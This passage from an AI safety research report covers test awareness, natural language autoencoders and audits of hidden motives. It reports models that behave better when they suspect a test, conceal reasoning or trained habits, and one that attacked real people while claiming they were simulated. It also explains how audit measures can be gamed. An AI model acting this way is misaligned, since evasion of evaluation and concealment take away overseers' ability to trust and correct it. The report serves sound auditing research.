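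The classifiers and refusal-trained models also learned rules rather than only storing examples, but those rules depended on wording that happened to accompany harm or safety in the training data. In Claude 4, the rules depended on format.

Better data can remove a particular shortcut, but the intended rule may also be harder to learn. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, analyzed a simple control problem in which a task Q determines the best rule K(Q) for choosing actions. They asked how much the best rule can change when the task changes slightly, using the largest possible value of

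‖K(Q₁) − K(Q₂)‖ / ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

over all pairs of different tasks. They proved that, under certain conditions, this value can be arbitrarily larger when the rule must also withstand worst-case disturbances. Two similar tasks may then require very different safe actions, so learning one reveals little about the other.

Experiments with a simulated drone and a language model that handled customer records fit this account. Models learned to imitate safe and unsafe teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but on new tasks they imitated the safe teacher considerably less well. Slutzky and colleagues conclude that more training on a limited set of tasks may not be enough, even if a model performs all of those tasks safely.

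## What internal evidence adds to a safety audit

Most of the safety training failures described so far showed up in models' outputs once someone tried the right input. The best reason to look inside a model anyway is that models now often recognize tests. A model that has learned to behave well whenever an input looks like a test could pass every test an auditor runs, yet might misbehave everywhere else.

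### Models that recognize a test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor them are weakening. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon noted in its written reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

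A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it, but there is evidence that awareness of a test changes behavior. *AI safety at the frontier* summarizes a 2025 experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's reasoning models. Removing signs of test awareness raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such signs lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%.

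Test awareness makes good results harder to trust, but bad results are still evidence of a problem. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or test awareness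 was the reason.

Auditors can read a model's written reasoning for signs of test awareness, but this is becoming less reliable. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any steps, whereas the previous limit was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for dangerous behavior, argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

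### Turning activations into words

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a tool that could reveal such unwritten awareness. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation h from one layer into a short text z. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training minimizes the average of

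‖h − reconstruction(z)‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text that allows a better reconstruction. Both first train on summaries that another model wrote, because some runs produced garbled text without this step. The finished NLAs recovered 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

This objective does not reward true statements, and the texts often contain false ones. For example, an NLA may name a historical source that the passage never mentions, although the source fits the period the passage is about. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across neighboring tokens and try to confirm them by other methods.

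Nobody can observe what a model believes, so readings of test awareness can't be checked against the truth. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) instead varies how much a situation resembles a test. Signs of awareness in the natural language autoencoder (NLA) texts became more common when researchers added a vector for "this is a test" to the activations, and less common when they subtracted it. More realistic prompts never produced more such signs than the originals. The signs appeared at rates of 16% on a test of destructive coding and 26% on a standard programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% in real conversations. On the destructive coding test, the model never mentioned any suspicion.

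These rates are useful for comparing tests, but they do not measure how strongly a model suspects it is being tested. The researchers sampled 50 tokens per response and counted the response as showing awareness if any of the 50 resulting texts did. On a blackmail test, this method found less awareness than the model had openly expressed.

### An audit with a planted motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help an auditor find a hidden motive. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by reward models, which score answers during training. One was for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide this.

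The auditor was an AI agent that could question the target and, in some conditions, use internal tools or search the training data. It succeeded if it discovered that the target had learned that its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. Without access to the training data, agents succeeded 12–15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other internal tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the response, and found text that described the habit as a known bias of reward models.

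The NLA still failed in most attempts, and its success depended on the layer. The output of an NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual preferences but never reward models. Using an NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd habits agents found. When agents could search the early training data, which contained the invented study, they did well without an NLA, and adding one did not help.

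An auditor who finds the motive in the activations still does not know how broadly it affects the model's behavior. The model might have learned 47 separate habits alongside the facts in the documents, or it might have learned to do whatever reward models score highly. The auditor could tell these apart by checking whether the model also acts on the five preferences that its later training left out.

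### A test on ordinary behavior

Similar tools gave less encouraging results on behavior that nobody had planted. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE, a system that finds odd behavior in ordinary models and tests its causes by editing prompts. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain `randomNum(max, min)`, a function with misleading parameter names, and misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30.

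The researchers turned such experiments into claims of the form "this edit would substantially change how often the behavior occurs". A claim counted as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it changed it by at most 15. They asked AI agents to estimate the probability that each claim was true. Some agents saw only the transcript. Others could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read activations: an NLA, a sparse autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations.

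None of the tools improved the predictions. This result held for two target models and three families of predicting agents. An overnight search for better prompts and settings did not change it. The tools sometimes helped, for example by revealing a memorized association, but about as often they missed the relevant information or misled the agent.

The researchers also trained models to predict the effects of edits on their own behavior. This worked even on kinds of prompts that the training had not covered. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the effects equally well, so there was no sign that the models drew on private knowledge of their own internals.

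### Why both results can hold

The planted motive was unrelated to the prompts, so the agent could notice it without knowing what to look for. A text about reward models stands out, for example, when the request was for an omelette recipe. In CHIVE, the cause was usually a feature of the prompt, and both the cause and the behavior were already visible in the transcript. The agent needed to know whether the first had produced the second, and Karvonen and colleagues found an explicit statement of that causal link in the NLA texts for only 0.6% of the claims whose edits had changed the behavior.

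The tasks also had different standards for success. In the motive audit, one good lead in a long investigation was enough, because the agent could follow it up by questioning the model. In CHIVE, the tool had to improve judgments on average, and the agents could not run their own experiments, because editing the prompt would have given them the answer.

An internal tool can also look more useful than it is if nobody checks what the transcript alone would have suggested. In one published NLA case study, a model kept giving the wrong answer to a math problem even though its own calculations were right. The proposed cause was that the model had memorized a wrong answer in training. Karvonen and colleagues report that Claude Opus could guess this cause from a description of the behavior, and could do the same for three other NLA case studies.

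Whether an office shortcut causes refusals is a CHIVE-like question, because the office is in the prompt, the refusal is in the output, and the auditor can test the link by replacing the office with a car. Unspoken test awareness is more like the planted motive, because the idea of a test may appear in the activations even when the prompt doesn't mention one. Internal tools are therefore more promising for detecting that a model has recognized a test than for showing that it behaved well because it recognized the test.

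This distinction matters for a figure that Anthropic published about Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator used internal tools to review transcripts from the company's automated audits, and a judge model scored whether awareness of a test had shaped a choice. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) reports that 43% of transcripts passed the threshold, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. The post objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much the awareness changed behavior, or in which direction. A companion post to CHIVE also concludes that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive until someone tests them by intervening.

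### Auditing one trained behavior

An auditor could combine these methods with those from earlier experiments to check a single behavior, such as refusing to help with theft:

1. **Name the rival rules.** The model might refuse theft, refuse anything that mentions an office, or refuse only when a request looks like a test. For each pair of rules, the auditor writes down inputs on which they disagree.
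2. **Train reference models.** Starting from the same base model, the auditor trains some models to be narrow and others to be broad. In this example, the narrow ones see theft only in offices, while the broad ones also see other thefts and harmless questions about offices. Training data do not guarantee a rule, so the auditor checks each model on inputs where the rules disagree.
3. **Calibrate the measure.** The auditor picks a layer, a measure and a threshold using some of the reference models, then counts errors on the rest, which should include models trained with different settings. The measure should also beat a forecast that uses only outputs.
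4. **Apply it to the target model,** without changing the layer or the threshold.
5. **Intervene.** The auditor transplants the "office" information from one request's activations into another's. If a harmless question then gets a refusal, the shortcut is at work.
6. **Test new cases on which the rules disagree,** preferably written by someone who has not seen the internal results.

Calibration needs more reference models than one might expect. If the measure flags 8 of 10 narrow models, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. Even with 32 of 40 flagged, the range is still 65% to 90%.

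For the office shortcut, the last step would be enough by itself, with much less work. The internal steps matter more when the auditor can't write a decisive test. The auditor can't be certain that any request will look real to a model that is good at detecting tests, but could instead subtract the "this is a test" vector from the activations and see whether the refusals stop. If they stopped, and subtracting other vectors of the same size had no such effect, that would be strong evidence that the refusals depended on test awareness. If nothing changed, the vector might have missed part of what the model uses to detect tests.

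### What a flag is worth

How much a reading should change the auditor's mind depends on how common narrow behaviors are. Suppose 20 of 100 trained behaviors are narrow, and a measure flags 80% of narrow behaviors and 20% of broad ones. It flags 16 of the 20 narrow behaviors and 16 of the 80 broad ones, so a flagged behavior has a 50% chance of being narrow. Of the 68 behaviors it does not flag, 4 are narrow, or about 6%.

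| Narrow behaviors overall | Narrow ones flagged | Broad ones flagged | Chance of narrowness after a flag | Chance after a clear reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| 5% | 80% | 20% | 17% | 1% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| 20% | 68% | 32% | 35% | 11% |

The numbers are illustrative, but the error rates in the first and last rows are consistent with one small experiment, the parentheses study, if its scores follow bell curves of equal width. In that study, attention statistics predicted a network's rule with an AUC of 0.88 for familiar training settings and 0.75 for unfamiliar ones. Moving to unfamiliar settings would nearly double the risk that remains after a clear reading.

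A flag is a reason to run more tests. Suppose the tests in the last step catch 90% of narrow behaviors and wrongly fail 5% of broad ones. A flagged behavior that fails them has a 95% chance of being narrow, and one that passes has about a 10% chance. This assumes that the errors of the measure and the tests are unrelated. Repeated behavioral tests often have related errors, because a model that recognizes one test will probably recognize the next, so ten passes may provide little more evidence than one. An internal measure can add information even if it is less accurate than a behavioral test, as long as it fails for different reasons.

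### Reference models and production models

All of these error rates come from reference models and may not hold for a production model. CHIVE is direct evidence for this concern, since tools that had worked on deliberately altered models gave no benefit on ordinary behavior. Developers also mix safety training with much other data, and in earlier experiments, mixing in ordinary text was enough to hide the traces of narrow fine-tuning.

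The auditor can reduce the problem by building the reference models from the developer's own checkpoints, with the same data mixture and training methods. Models whose failures arose naturally, such as the Claude 4 models in *Teaching Claude Why*, would be even better references. Distinguishing those models from later, repaired versions would be a more realistic test of a measure than detecting any planted motive. If a target's readings fall outside the range seen in the reference models, the auditor should treat the result as missing, because the calibration doesn't cover such cases.

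This reply only partly works, because comparable checkpoints exist only for failures that someone has already found. The narrow behavior that worries an auditor most may be a kind that no reference model has.

### When developers train against the measure

A measure may also stop working once developers use it as a target. If training rewards a favorable reading, the model can learn to produce that reading without changing the rule it follows. In the two-layer networks described earlier, rescaling the hidden units would be enough to change the reading this way.

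Developers can weaken a measure without training on it directly. Suppose a training method always produces a narrow behavior, and the measure misses 20% of such cases. If the errors are independent, a developer who retrains the model until the measure detects no problem has an 89% chance of getting that result within ten attempts. The released model would then have the same narrow behavior as the rejected ones.

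The simplest protection is to keep the audit measure out of training and the choice between candidate models. Developers could use one measure while they work, and an outside auditor could reserve another measure and new test cases for the final candidate. The auditor would also need to know how many versions the developer had tried. Interventions offer some further protection, because rescaling a unit does not hide the effect of setting it to zero.
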